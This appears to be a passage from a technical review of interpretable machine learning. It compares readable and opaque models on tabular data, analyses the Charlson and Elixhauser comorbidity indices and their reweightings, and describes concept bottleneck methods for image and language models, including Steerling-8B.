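These losses seem to contradict Rudin's view that transparency need not reduce accuracy. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) says this view applies to most tables with noisy outcomes, where cases with the same features can turn out differently. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate in images and text, where the input usually determines the answer.

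The argument relies on the "Rashomon effect", in which many different models predict about equally well. Noise makes complex models less reliable on new data, so analysts tend to choose simpler ones. Among simpler models, a larger share perform about as well as the best. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how noisier data can increase this share. When many models perform almost equally well, some are likely to be easy to read. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an example from credit scoring, where a single decision tree is right about 72% of the time, comparable to the best opaque models.

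The two experiments fit this argument only in part. The psychiatric outcome is noisy, since even the forest is wrong for a third of patients, while star ratings follow closely from the words of the reviews. The loss in percentage points is much smaller on patients than on reviews, as Rudin's condition would suggest, but not as a share of the forest's gain over guessing. Rudin also considers plain linear models too simple for many problems, and prefers optimised decision trees or sums of curves. Her argument doesn't require the model to use concepts that a particular user already had in mind.

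Recent comparisons on tabular data have had mixed results. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models that add up curves with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example in Rudin's favour. It used a survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. With 37 features, ten models had areas under the curve between 0.8395 and 0.8440. Logistic regression reached 0.8405, and the explainable boosting machine, which adds up curves and some pairwise effects, reached 0.8430.

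On such data, the choice of features matters far more than the choice of model. Adding an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan as features would have raised every model's result by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues excluded both because they tend to follow from heart disease instead of helping to detect it.

On some other datasets, the choice of model matters a great deal. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores averaged over the classes for seven datasets. On three datasets, logistic regression came within 4 points of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, but on three others it trailed by 41 to 62 points. A single decision tree closed most of the gap on two of those last three, which supports Rudin's point that a readable model need not be linear.

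The broadest comparison comes from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that keeps adding new methods. It ranks them by Elo scores, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a lead of 400 points means that a method should win about 91% of direct comparisons. *TabAbax* (2026) gives these scores for 51 datasets as of November 2026:

| Method | Elo score |
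|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the highest-ranked foundation model | 1,957 |
| LightGBM, boosted decision trees | 1,368 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,220 |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 |
| Linear model | 949 |

A tabular foundation model is a large network that, after training on many tables, can make predictions for a new one without further training. The explainable boosting machine ranks above the random forest, the strongest model in Lage and Doshi-Velez's experiments, but far below the foundation models. These have advanced so quickly that RealMLP, the neural network that led the benchmark in 2025, is now in 21st place. However, Elo scores count wins and ignore their margins, so a method can win nearly every comparison by too little to matter to a hospital.

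None of these comparisons includes a concept layer. The explainable boosting machine is readable with 37 survey questions, but with 989 codes a reader would have to examine 989 curves, which is the problem the association table was meant to solve. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that most readable models performed similarly on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks, with the explainable boosting machine slightly ahead. If that also holds for models built on concepts, replacing the weighted sum with a more complex prediction layer would recover little of the lost accuracy, and it would be better to work on improving the concepts.

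## Comorbidity indices as a two-layer model in everyday use

Comorbidity indices are two-layer models that health researchers have used for decades. An index summarizes a patient's illnesses, apart from the one being treated, in a single number, so that researchers comparing hospitals or treatments can account for how ill the patients already were. The Charlson and Elixhauser indices are among the most widely used.

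Published lists of diagnosis codes define 17 conditions in the Charlson index and 30 or 31 in the usual Elixhauser index, depending on whether hypertension counts as one condition or two. A condition counts as present if any code on its list appears in the patient's record, an OR rule like the one in Lage and Doshi-Velez's concept layer. The index then adds up whole-number weights for the conditions present. The total is a score, not a probability, and researchers often enter it into another model with age and sex.

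### Where the lists and weights came from

Charlson, Pompei and colleagues (1987) derived the first index from 559 medical patients, whom they followed for a year (*A new method of classifying prognostic comorbidity in longitudinal studies*). Mortality rose from 12% among patients with a score of 0 to 85% among those with 5 or more. According to *Charlson Index (CI)*, an archived description of the instrument, the weights are rounded relative risks. A condition that multiplied the risk of death by 1.2 to 1.5 got 1 point, and one that multiplied it by 6 or more got 6. Conditions with a relative risk below 1.2 got no points, so no weight could be negative.

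Charlson's group found the conditions by reading patients' charts, and clinicians can still score the index that way. *Rules for Completing the Charlson Comorbidity Index (CCI)*, a form from the university hospital in Lausanne (CHUV), defines dementia as a chronic cognitive deficit. Scoring the index from billing records requires a list of codes for each condition. According to *Evaluation of risk adjustment performance of diagnosis-based and medication-based comorbidity indices* (Ie, Tang and colleagues, 2022), Deyo's group wrote such a list in 1992 and merged leukaemia and lymphoma into "any malignancy", which reduced the original 19 conditions to 17. Other groups wrote different lists for the same conditions. One list used only the first three characters of each code, so it could not separate diabetes with complications from diabetes without them.

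The Elixhauser index began as a concept layer with no weights. In *Comorbidity measures for use with administrative data*, Elixhauser, Steiner and colleagues (1998) defined 30 conditions using 1.78 million hospital stays in California. They advised against combining them into one score, because the same condition affects different patient groups differently.

When hospitals adopted ICD-10, the tenth revision of the international diagnosis codes, both indices needed new code lists. Quan, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote them and describe the process in *Coding Algorithms for Defining Comorbidities in ICD-9-CM and ICD-10 Administrative Data* (2005). Two coders independently searched for suitable codes. Four physicians then judged whether each code fitted its condition, and a fifth helped with the few disagreements. The physicians answered the same kind of question as Lage and Doshi-Velez's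 simulated user, but they reviewed every candidate code and could also add missing ones.

The review also led Quan's group to revise the older lists. They moved several codes for severe depression from "psychoses" to "depression" and removed unspecified anaemia from "deficiency anaemia". Among the same 56,585 patients in Calgary, the share with deficiency anaemia fell from 4.6% to 1.2%. They fitted new weights for each version of the lists and compared how well the models ranked patients who died above survivors, using the area under the curve (AUC). The revision raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.859 for the Charlson conditions and from 0.868 to 0.878 for the Elixhauser conditions.

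In *A modification of the Elixhauser comorbidity measures into a point system*, van Walraven, Austin and colleagues (2009) created the single score that Elixhauser's group had advised against. Using records from the Ottawa Hospital, they gave weights to 21 of the 30 conditions, from −7 for drug abuse to +12 for metastatic cancer. The score reached an AUC of 0.763, against 0.760 for a model with a separate weight for every condition and 0.745 for the Charlson score. Combining the conditions therefore didn't measurably lower the AUC across the hospital as a whole, though this doesn't resolve the objection about different groups of patients.

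### New weights from Freiburg

In October 2026, Kaier, Hazard and colleagues published new weights for both indices in *Data-driven reweighting of the Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidity indices*. They kept Quan's lists and estimated the weights from 198,819 stays at the university hospital in Freiburg, Germany, between 2012 and 2015. Roughly 4,600 of the stays (about 2.3%) ended in death, which is ample for estimating 31 weights.

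They first fitted an ordinary logistic regression. Then they fitted it again with an adaptive lasso, a version of the L1 penalty that divides the penalty on each weight by the size of that weight's first estimate:

prediction error + λ · (|w_1| / |first estimate of w_1| + … + |w_C| / |first estimate of w_C|)

A condition that looked weak in the first model therefore faces a heavier penalty and drops out more easily. The procedure removed 10 of the 31 Elixhauser conditions and 4 of the 17 Charlson conditions. Finally, they turned the remaining coefficients into points with a rule from 2003:

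points = coefficient / 0.30, rounded to the nearest whole number

One point multiplies the odds of death by e^0.30, or about 1.35. Coagulopathy, a disorder of blood clotting, has a coefficient of 1.35, which divided by 0.30 gives 4.5 and rounds to 5 points. Uncomplicated hypertension has a coefficient of −0.39, which gives −1.3 and rounds to −1.

Take a patient whose record contains codes for heart failure (I50), atrial fibrillation (I48), a low platelet count (D69.6), high blood pressure (I10) and obesity (E66). Each code switches on one Elixhauser condition:

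| Condition | Van Walraven's points | Freiburg coefficient | Coefficient / 0.30 | Freiburg points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 7 | 0.57 | 1.90 | 2 |
| Cardiac arrhythmia | 5 | 0.83 | 2.77 | 3 |
| Coagulopathy | 3 | 1.35 | 4.50 | 5 |
| Uncomplicated hypertension | 0 | −0.39 | −1.30 | −1 |
| Obesity | −4 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −1 |
| Total | 11 | 2.00 | 6.67 | 8 |

The two systems use different units, so the fall from 11 to 8 does not mean that the new weights put this patient at lower risk. One of van Walraven's points adds only about 0.1 to the log-odds. Compared with a patient who has none of the conditions, 11 old points multiply the odds of death by about 3, and 8 new points multiply them by about 11. The factor of 11 is partly due to rounding, which goes upwards for all five conditions. The unrounded coefficients multiply the odds by 7.4.

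Patients' rankings don't depend on the units, but they can change a great deal between the old points and the new ones. A second patient, with liver disease and chronic lung disease, scores 14 under the old points, more than the first patient, but only 1 under the new ones. Of the first patient's conditions, the Charlson index counts only heart failure, which was worth 1 point and is now worth 4.

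### How much the new weights help

Kaier and colleagues tested the weights on three other groups of German patients. The table gives the AUC for death in hospital before and after reweighting:

| Patients | Charlson | Elixhauser |
|---|---|---|
| Freiburg, used to set the weights | 0.759 → 0.786 | 0.832 → 0.865 |
| Surgery for endometrial cancer | 0.798 → 0.810 | 0.860 → 0.873 |
| Planned closure of a pouch in the heart | 0.679 → 0.714 | 0.780 → 0.818 |
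| Emergency treatment for a heart attack | 0.588 → 0.594 | 0.708 → 0.766 |

The new weights help in every group, but the choice of conditions matters more. The Elixhauser index with its old weights ranks patients better than the Charlson index with its new ones in all four groups. Among heart attack patients, new weights improve the Charlson index's performance by 0.006, while switching to the Elixhauser index with its old weights improves performance by 0.120. Charlson's 17 conditions leave out arrhythmia, coagulopathy and disturbances of fluid and salt balance. However, Gea-Izquierdo, Ruiz-Urbaez and colleagues (2025), in *Elixhauser Comorbidity Measure and Charlson Comorbidity Index*, report that the Charlson index predicted death better than the Elixhauser index among Spanish diabetes patients with invasive pneumococcal disease.

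Some of the Elixhauser index's advantage may also come from conditions that began in hospital. German billing codes usually don't show whether a patient arrived with a clotting disorder (coagulopathy) or developed it while deteriorating. Kaier and colleagues note that this is a particular problem for predicting complications. The reweighted index reached an AUC of 0.900 for severe bleeding after a heart attack, but the code for a clotting disorder may partly describe the bleeding itself.

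The Calgary records do show when a condition arose. When Quan and colleagues counted only conditions present on admission, the AUC with the ICD-10 lists fell from 0.870 to 0.854 for Elixhauser and from 0.860 to 0.845 for Charlson. Including later conditions had therefore inflated both AUCs by about 0.015.

### Negative weights for obesity, drug abuse and depression

A reader who sees −7 beside "drug abuse" could easily conclude that drug use protects hospital patients. The sign is not a peculiarity of Ottawa. Sharma, Schwendimann and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidity indices with different weightings*, derived Swiss weights from half of 6.09 million stays in 102 hospitals. Of the 31 conditions, 16 went with higher mortality and 13 with lower mortality. The table compares odds ratios, which do not depend on the size of a point, and gives the points in brackets:

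| Condition | Ottawa | Switzerland | Freiburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 2.97 (11) | 3.83 (16) | 1.43 (1) |
| Coagulopathy | 1.30 (3) | 2.12 (9) | 3.86 (5) |
| Uncomplicated hypertension | not included (0) | 0.69 (−4) | 0.68 (−1) |
| Obesity | 0.64 (−4) | 0.59 (−6) | 0.70 (−1) |
| Drug abuse | 0.50 (−7) | 0.67 (−5) | 0.77 (−1) |
| Depression | 0.73 (−3) | 0.73 (−3) | 0.85 (−1) |

Sharma and colleagues calculated their points by dividing each coefficient by the smallest one, 0.084. Anyone can repeat the division. For depression it gives −3.7, which rounds to −4, so the published −3 is apparently wrong.

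Kaier's and Sharma's groups reject the idea that these conditions protect patients. Stausberg and Hagn also reject it, and in *New Morbidity and Comorbidity Scores based on the Structure of the ICD-10* they call van Walraven's negative weights an artefact of the statistical method.

One explanation, suggested by Sharma and colleagues, is that coders are much more likely to record anaemia or hypertension when a patient has few serious problems. Kaier and colleagues add that planned admissions, which are usually less dangerous, have more complete records of such conditions. This effect could be strong. Suppose 20,000 severely ill patients have a 10% risk of death and 80,000 others have a 1% risk. In both groups, 40% have hypertension, which has no effect on survival. Coders record it for 80% of the milder cases who have it but only 30% of the severe ones. Then 1.8% of patients with recorded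 hypertension die, against 3.2% of everyone else, and the odds ratio is 0.55. The effect would disappear if the model's other conditions fully captured who was severely ill, but they rarely can.

There is good evidence that records are incomplete. AHRQ's *Elixhauser Comorbidity Software Refined for ICD-10-CM User Guide, v2025.1* (2024), which covers the official American version of the index, warns that a condition may be missing because it did not affect the treatment. *Weekend admissions may be associated with poorer recording of long-term comorbidities* found that, in emergency admissions of patients known to have the condition, diabetes was recorded 89% of the time but heart failure only 53%. In Australia, *Incidence and Variation of Discrepancies in Recording Chronic Conditions* found gaps in the recording of hypertension in 81% of cases where coding was least thorough and 35% where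 it was most thorough.

Missing codes alone can't make a harmful condition look protective, though. *Associations between chronic conditions and death in hospital among adults*, a Canadian study of COVID-19 patients, points out that missing codes tend to pull an association towards zero, because the comparison group then includes people who have the condition. The sign reverses only if coders omit the condition more often for patients who are more likely to die. That is plausible, but none of these studies measures it directly.

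The other explanation is that each weight depends on the rest of the model. Complicated hypertension means high blood pressure with heart or kidney disease. In the Swiss data, 15.4% of the patients who died had it, compared with 7.3% of the survivors, an unadjusted odds ratio of about 2.3. Adjusting for age, sex, hospital and the other conditions lowers the ratio to 0.79.

The code lists help explain the reversal. Code I11.0, for heart failure caused by high blood pressure, is on Quan's lists for both "heart failure" and "complicated hypertension". With the Freiburg weights, it adds 2 points for the first and subtracts 2 for the second, so the patient scores no higher than someone with no listed condition. The negative weight makes little sense alone because it corrects the heart failure weight in patients who have both conditions.

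This explanation works less well for obesity and drug abuse, which were already rarer among the Swiss patients who died than among survivors. Drug users in hospital may be younger than other patients, but the odds ratio for drug abuse was still 0.67 after the Swiss model adjusted for age. For these two conditions, selective recording or less dangerous reasons for admission seem more likely.

Kaier and colleagues advise users to judge the index by its overall performance and not by the contribution of individual conditions. This is sensible for their weights, but it gives up much of the benefit of a readable prediction layer. The negative weights for obesity and hypertension could also distort comparisons between hospitals. If a health authority used the score to calculate expected deaths at each hospital, a hospital that recorded these conditions more carefully would have a lower expected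 number, and its actual deaths would look worse.

### Revising lists and weights

Weights go out of date as treatment improves. AIDS had 6 points in Charlson's index, the maximum. The Freiburg model left AIDS out, and in the Swiss model AIDS had no clear association with death in about 2,400 stays. *Updating and validating the Charlson comorbidity index and score for risk adjustment* (2011) estimated new Charlson weights from Calgary data. Of the 17 weights, only five stayed the same, five fell to zero, three fell but stayed above zero, and four rose.

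New weights do not improve prediction in every country. The Calgary weights raised the AUC in Australia from 0.808 to 0.825 and helped slightly in Canada and Japan, but they lowered it slightly in France, New Zealand and Switzerland. The Freiburg and Swiss weights also differ widely for liver disease, although both groups used Quan's lists on records from neighbouring countries and overlapping years. Local weights may therefore be worth estimating even when the lists can stay the same.

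The lists become outdated because new codes appear and a new coding system can divide diseases differently. Dementia was recorded in 0.5% of Calgary patients with the lists that Deyo's group wrote for the previous system, and in 2.8% a year later under ICD-10, mainly because ICD-10 classifies dementia differently. AHRQ updates its lists every year and has expanded its original 29 conditions to 38. For 18 of them, including coagulopathy, it now also requires information on whether the condition was present on admission.

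Because the two layers are separate, people can revise one without rebuilding the other. AHRQ publishes two sets of weights for the same 38 conditions, one for death in hospital and one for readmission. The software described in comorbidipy's *Elixhauser Comorbidity Index* lets users switch between van Walraven's and the Swiss weights with one setting. The lists of codes for each condition are also public, though they are much longer than Lage and Doshi-Velez's lists. The lookup table in medicalcoder's *Elixhauser Comorbidities*, which covers several versions of the index, has 11,294 rows. People can still review such lists because the codes form a hierarchy, so one entry such as "I50" covers all the heart failure codes beneath it.

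The lists and weights are not fully separable, because each weight was estimated with a particular list. After Quan's group removed unspecified anaemia from the list for "deficiency anaemia", the label applied to about a quarter as many patients. A weight estimated with the older list would therefore describe a different group under the same name. Anyone who changes a list substantially should estimate the weights again, and anyone who reports a score should state which versions of the list and weights they used.

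Old versions also stay in use after better ones appear. In November 2026, Kreutzberg, Tsatsaronis and colleagues compared several measures of illness on data from 1.3 million insured Germans in *Comparative predictive performance of the PopGrouper*. They used Quan's lists from 2005 and the original Charlson weights, which give AIDS 6 points. The Charlson index explained 13.2% of the variation in the logarithm of the next year's health costs, and the Elixhauser conditions explained 18.6%. The PopGrouper, a newer system that sorts people into 776 groups, explained 35.8%. It also uses age, sex and earlier use of health care, so its lead does not come from better diagnosis lists alone.

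## Images and language models, whose raw features have no names

An association table works only if someone can judge its entries. A psychiatrist can decide whether lorazepam is evidence of anxiety, but nobody can decide whether pixel 4,017 is evidence of "striped", because stripes can appear anywhere in a photograph and the same pixel may be dark in both striped and plain pictures. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has 150,528 raw features.

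Researchers therefore build concepts from a neural network's activations, which can respond to a shape or texture wherever it appears and so are much better material than pixels. But they don't have names either, and a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. The entries in the table have to become numbers of any size and sign instead of zeros and ones:

c_j = v_1j·a_1 + v_2j·a_2 + … + v_nj·a_n

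Here a_1 to a_n are the activations for one image, and the numbers v_1j to v_nj form the *concept vector* v_j. A reader can still see the concept's name, its value for each image, and the column that defines it. But for a typical network, the column for "striped" consists of 2,048 numbers such as 0.013 and −0.207, each attached to an activation that nobody can describe.

So the user can't check associations one at a time. They can only look at images with a high or low value for the concept and judge whether those images fit the name. This is the case-by-case work that Lage and Doshi-Velez's method avoids. The source of the vectors determines how much of this work can be done, and how well.

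### Vectors fitted to labelled examples

Suppose someone collects pictures with and without stripes and runs them through a trained network. A linear classifier can then learn to separate the two groups by their activations, and its weights serve as the vector for "striped". Yuksekgonul and colleagues used such vectors in 2023 to build *post-hoc concept bottleneck models*, which leave the trained network as it is and replace only its last step. The value of a concept is the position of the image's activations along the vector:

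c_j = (a · v_j) / ‖v_j‖²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and ‖v_j‖ is the vector's length. A weighted sum of the concept values then gives a score for each class.

The user can check whether the example pictures share anything besides the concept. If every striped picture shows a zebra, the vector may represent the shape of a horse or the colour of dry grass instead of stripes. The user can also measure concept accuracy on labelled pictures that the classifier has not used. Neither check shows which part of a picture the vector responds to. The network may also represent the concept in a form that a simple classifier can't recover, which may be why adding concepts afterwards worked less well for Koh and colleagues.

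Concept labels take a lot of work to make. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) could not include post-hoc models in its comparison on ImageNet because that collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes has no concept labels. Newer methods use a program to make the labels. One of them, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector that can search for anything described in words. The original version searches for each concept only in images of the classes that are supposed to have it, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* corrects this by running the detector on every image for every concept. On ImageNet, that would have taken about 300 days on a single graphics processor.

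### Vectors taken from text

An image-text model makes it possible to do without labelled images. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It turns pictures and phrases into vectors of the same length, and its training moves the vector of a picture close to the vector of its caption. The value of a concept can then be the cosine similarity between the picture and the concept's name:

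c_j = (picture vector · phrase vector) / (‖picture vector‖ · ‖phrase vector‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1. *Label-free* concept bottleneck models, another design from 2023, take their phrases from a language model, which lists typical features of each class. If the network that processes the images isn't CLIP, the method fits each vector v_j so that its values across the training images follow CLIP's similarities, which replace human labels.

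A user can read the phrases and delete the useless ones. For photographs of skin lesions, the language model's lists included "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show, and "medical report". Checking whether CLIP's vector for "has stripes" responds to stripes is harder, because that again requires looking at many images.

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, apply the idea to CLIP's own predictions. CLIP can classify a picture without any training on the classes, by choosing the class name whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Their method, EZPC, puts the vectors of the concept phrases side by side in a matrix A, and uses it to compute concept values for the picture and for each class name:

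picture: c = vA

class k: c_k = t_k·A

score of class k = c_1·c_k1 + c_2·c_k2 + … + c_m·c_km

Here v is the picture's vector, t_k is the vector of the class name and m is the number of concepts. The weight of "has feathers" for the class "sparrow" is therefore the value that the word "sparrow" gets for "has feathers". EZPC needs no pictures of sparrows to set this weight, so it can score classes it was not trained on.

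Training then adjusts A towards two goals:

loss = distance of A from the original phrase vectors + λ · difference from CLIP's predictions

Accuracy and good explanations conflict, so choosing λ by accuracy alone would lead to worse explanations. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, raising λ from 1 to 10 improved accuracy on the classes used in training from 69.9% to 70.7%, but at λ = 100 the explanations contained concepts unrelated to the picture.

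EZPC's accuracy is close to CLIP's on most of its tests. On bird species it scores 46.5% against CLIP's 47.4%, and on all 1,000 ImageNet classes it scores 48.1% against 53.0%. These figures combine accuracy on classes seen in training and classes not seen in training. With a larger image-text model and 100 classes, the difference is 0.2 points.

Each ImageNet score is a sum over 4,751 concepts. Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction because the terms add up to the score, but a display of the top five leaves out thousands of terms. Agreement with CLIP is also weak evidence that the concepts are named correctly, because a matrix with more columns than CLIP's vectors have entries can leave the original comparison almost unchanged, whatever the columns are called.

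### Vectors found first and named afterwards

A method that starts from a name may be looking for something the network has never learned. The alternative is to search the activations for recurring patterns and work out afterwards what they mean. Schrodi and colleagues do this with matrix factorisation in a model they call UCBM. They put the activations of all training images in a matrix H, with one row per image, and look for two matrices whose product is close to it:

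minimise ‖H − UC‖²

Each row of C is a concept vector that all images share, and each row of U records how much of each concept one image contains. The entries can't be negative, so the method can only add parts together to describe an image. The value of a concept for a new image is again a cosine similarity. UCBM subtracts a learned offset from each value, keeps the k largest results and sets the others to zero before taking the weighted sum.

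A concept found this way at first has only a number, such as "concept 1985". The user looks at the pieces of images that match it best and judges what they have in common. Schrodi and colleagues also edited some pictures, and when they removed the blade from a photograph of a saw, the value of concept 1985 fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25. Such an edit tests the content of a concept more directly than examples do, but it covers only one object at a time.

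M-CBM, the method in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, uses a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that rewrites the activations a as a longer list of values h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

h = max(0, W_E·(a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_D·h + b_D

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · (|h_1| + |h_2| + … + |h_m|)

The W's and b's are learned numbers. The last term is an L1 penalty like the one that shortens a weighted sum, but on the values instead of the weights. Each entry of h is a candidate concept. The language model GPT-4.1 receives ten images where the entry is high and ten where it is zero, and proposes a name.

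In M-CBM, this name is only a guess. For each concept, GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images as showing it or not, and a new concept layer is trained on these labels. The autoencoder therefore determines only which concepts are used, and their final definitions come from labelled examples, as in a post-hoc model. Naming and labelling the 2,648 ImageNet concepts cost a little over $400, or about 16 cents each.

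The user can read the names, look through the marked images and check how well the concept layer reproduces the marks. On ImageNet the average area under the curve is 0.89, and for the worst tenth of concepts it is 0.78. On skin lesions the figures are 0.81 and 0.67. But the reference marks also come from GPT-4.1, so a high score means only that the layer has learned GPT-4.1's use of the name. Some names are also doubtful. A few concepts for ordinary moles refer to skin tone, probably because the highlighted part of the image included the surrounding skin.

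Fewer concepts would make the names easier to check. *AnyBottle* selects a few dozen of the autoencoder's concepts before naming any of them. It starts from the images where the readable model matches an opaque model least well, and adds the concept that best explains the difference. Having so few concepts makes it practical for a program to test each name on edited images, for example by changing an object's colour to see whether the concept follows colour or shape. *AnyBottle* still recommends that a person review the names, since a well-named concept can be useful to the model for the wrong reason.

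### Accuracy and the number of concepts

The M-CBM paper compares the methods at the same level of brevity. It adjusts the penalty on the weights until an average of five concepts makes up 95% of a class's score, by the measure described earlier. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

| Model | Bird species | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
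| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every image labelled | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly to run |
| Label-free model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

M-CBM loses 3 to 7 points against the network it is built on, while the label-free model loses 14 to 19. Much of the difference between methods comes from the limit of five concepts. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, the label-free model's accuracy on birds rises to 71.1%, and M-CBM's only to 74.2%. The drawback of a high limit is that even random words predict well when they replace the concept names.

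"Five concepts" is also an average per class, and an ImageNet model scores 1,000 classes for every image. Schrodi and colleagues count every concept that is not zero for an image and affects the score of at least one class. By that count, a version of VLG-CBM with five weights per class used about 3,019 concepts for each image, and the label-free model used 4,238. UCBM used 42, but predicted better than the earlier concept models on most tests.

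How many concepts a reader needs to see depends on the question. Someone asking why the model preferred "modem" to "radio" only needs to compare the few concepts behind those two scores. M-CBM separates the two classes mainly by indicator lights and control knobs. To confirm that nothing else influenced the result, the reader would need to see every active concept.

Intervention works in all these models as it does in Koh and colleagues' models. M-CBM misdiagnosed one skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma because of a high value for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that value to zero produced the correct diagnosis.

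### From images to language models

Words already have names, so word lists such as LIWC's can build named concepts directly from them. But a language model predicts each word from all the text before it, and lists of single words capture little of that context. Concept layers for language models therefore also use activations.

How much a reader can work out depends on where the concepts are in the network. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 days. They place a sparse autoencoder in the middle of the network and have a language model sort its 8,192 features into clinical concepts and artefacts, such as note templates. During training they subtract the artefacts from the activations. Several opaque layers follow, so a concept has no fixed weight in the prediction. Mu and Chen estimate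 its effect by multiplying its value by the slope of the prediction in its direction. On 30 test notes, ranking concepts by these estimates gave almost the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing each one (a rank correlation of 0.976), but the estimates are still approximations.

Steerling-8B, a language model the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, avoids the approximation by putting its concepts at the very end. Barbiero describes it as the largest public language model with interpretability built into its design, as of August 2026. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the details.

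An ordinary language model ends with a list of activations h for each position in the text. Every *token* y in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) has a vector W_y, and the token's score is h · W_y. Steerling-8B first divides h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = k_1·K_1 + k_2·K_2 + …

û = u_1·U_1 + u_2·U_2 + …

The first part adds up the vectors of 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by a value k_i between 0 and 1. The second does the same for about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model learned without labels. The *residual*, ε, is whatever the concepts leave over. Since the output step only multiplies and adds, the score divides in the same way:

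score of y = sum of k_i·(K_i · W_y) + sum of u_j·(U_j · W_y) + ε · W_y

This has the same form as the weighted sum in the prediction layer. The weight of named concept i for token y is K_i · W_y, and a function similar to the sigmoid turns the scores of all tokens into probabilities. Guide Labs allows at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts at each position. But with a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens, the named concepts alone have about 3.4 billion weights. A clinician could approve four weights in advance, but nobody can approve billions, so a reader can only examine the contributions to one piece of text at a time.

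One of Guide Labs' examples is an answer to the question of whether to put all one's savings into one stock. The top five concepts for one passage are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". The last two concern the form of the text rather than its subject. The largest contribution is less than three times the fifth, so no single concept explains the passage.

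### What the exact split guarantees

The contributions add up exactly to the score. They also predict the result of an intervention at the output step. If someone lowers k_i by 0.5 and leaves the other parts unchanged, the score of token y changes by exactly −0.5·(K_i · W_y).

The concept parts k̂ and û and the residual always add up to h, even if every concept vector is random, because the residual is defined as h − k̂ − û. An edit to a concept works only if the residual keeps its old value, since recalculating the residual would cancel the edit.

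Guide Labs recognises that the split could be exact and still uninformative if the residual did most of the work. An earlier design had no residual. In the version that Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe, the output depended only on k̂ + û. When Guide Labs later trained small models with and without a residual, the ones without it were so much less capable that the company kept it. It now measures how much of each score comes from concepts:

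concept share = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The average for the finished model is 0.876, which leaves about 12% for the residual. The 0.876 includes both the discovered concepts and those named before training.

A small residual can also decide which token wins. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Part of the score | "stock" | "bond" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 6.0 | 6.2 |
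| Discovered concepts | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Residual | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Total | 9.6 | 8.8 |

The concept share is 94% for "stock" and 95% for "bond", but without the residual, "bond" would outscore "stock" by 9.3 to 9.0. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the model, reports that removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several standard tests. This suggests that the residual rarely decides the answers to those tests, though it doesn't show the same for open-ended writing.

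The split also begins very late, after a large transformer, the usual kind of network for language, has produced the activations h through calculations nobody can follow. By the last layer, the activations must already contain most of what determines the next word. "Investing and Capital Markets" might be active because the network has effectively determined that the next word is "stock", rather than being the reason for that word. The contributions describe what the final activations consist of, but not how the network computed them. Guide Labs likewise says that its guarantee covers particular questions about an output and does not make the whole model understandable.

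### How Guide Labs made the labels

Nobody could label a trillion words by hand, so Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas. It first divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model attach tags such as "car failure" or "machine learning" to each. This produced about 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted them into 80,000 groups, and a language model rejected about 17,000 groups as incoherent and named the rest. Merging near-duplicates left 33,606 concepts. Guide Labs added 126 labels for tone, demographic references and safety-related content. A smaller network then learned to assign the labels and applied them to about 11 billion passages.

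The names come from a language model, so Guide Labs asked people to check a sample. Nine people read lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, without seeing the label's name. They judged that 55% of the lists formed a recognisable concept and that 17% did not. Eight people then rated, from 1 to 5, how well various names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

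The names are therefore at least as good as people's, but the study covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library. It also compared the names with labelled text, not with the vectors inside Steerling-8B. To check the vectors, Guide Labs looked at which tokens each one favours and had a language model rate how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

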